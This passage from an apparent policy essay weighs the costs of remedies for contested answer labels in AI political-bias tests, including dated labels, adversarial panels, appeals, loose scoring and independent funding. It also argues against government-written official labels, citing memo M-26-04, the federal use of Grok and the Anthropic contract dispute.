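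### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to date every label and publish the reasons for it. Rechecking each of the 1,500 claims every two years would take experts 750 hours a year, if each recheck took as long as the original three-person review. Publishing the reasons lets critics find mistakes, but it also lets developers train their models on the answers. Testers could instead publish only some of the labels each year and replace those claims in the next version of the test.

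Letting opposing sides choose the panel would make it harder for either to call the labels rigged. But each side might choose loyal advocates over good judges. In the immigration experiment, other researchers reviewed each team's methods without knowing whose they were. Borjas and Breznau report that teams with strong views for or against immigration got lower marks than moderate teams. A party could also make a settled claim look disputed by filling five of a panel's ten seats with people who deny it. It would be safer to start with a list of qualified specialists and let each side strike some names, as lawyers do with jurors. However, this can't add conservatives to a field that has hardly any.

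Appeals would let outsiders correct a label between reviews, but they could easily take as much expert time as the labelling did. If people appealed 150 labels and five experts each spent two hours on every appeal, the total would be 1,500 hours. AI companies would have the most money to spend on appeals and would mostly contest labels that hurt their own scores. Limiting appeals to new evidence, or to evidence that the panel overlooked, would keep their number down.

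Testers can also score disputed claims loosely. If half the panel chose "open" and half chose "leaning yes", testers could accept either answer without penalty. This takes almost no extra work and stops small differences between experts from affecting the score. But it gives people a reason to manufacture disputes, because a wide enough range of labels would let any answer pass. Dropping disputed claims has the same problem.

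None of these remedies works well if the organisation that runs the test has a stake in the result. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises memo M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate their own models. Users' complaints about a model also go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. Hickok calls for independent evaluations and a public way to report problems.

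Someone has to pay for independent evaluation. A business that sells evaluations, such as Forum AI, has a reason not to upset its customers. Foundations could pay instead, though many have political leanings. Using several evaluators with different funders would make bias in any one of them easier to notice, but each would need its own experts.

### Official labels and free speech

A government could easily pay for labels, but it would be the most dangerous body to write them. In the article for Forum AI, Andy Hall objects that letting officials judge particular answers leads to the state control of information that the First Amendment is meant to prevent.

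Government agencies already publish scientific advice, and anyone may contradict it. Official labels for which questions are settled would be different if companies lost money by contradicting them. A government generally has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what companies tell the public. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers, so a purchasing rule could change the answers everyone gets.

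Governments may also apply such rules selectively. Hickok's organisation and others warned the budget office that xAI's Grok broke the administration's own requirement of neutral and objective AI, partly because it had repeated Holocaust denial talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Hall wrote in March 2026 that the administration had just cut Anthropic out of all federal contracts in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. In justifying this, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department's AI "will not be woke".

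Official labels could also change after each election. One administration might mark the human cause of global warming as "open", and the next might mark a weakly supported claim about gender medicine as "firm yes". People who trust the current government with this power should consider how their opponents would use it.

A symmetry test has an advantage for government purchasing, because an agency can ask for one without declaring which political claims are true. An agency that also wants to know how accurate a model is could request results from several independent evaluators and publish them all, without making any evaluator's labels official.
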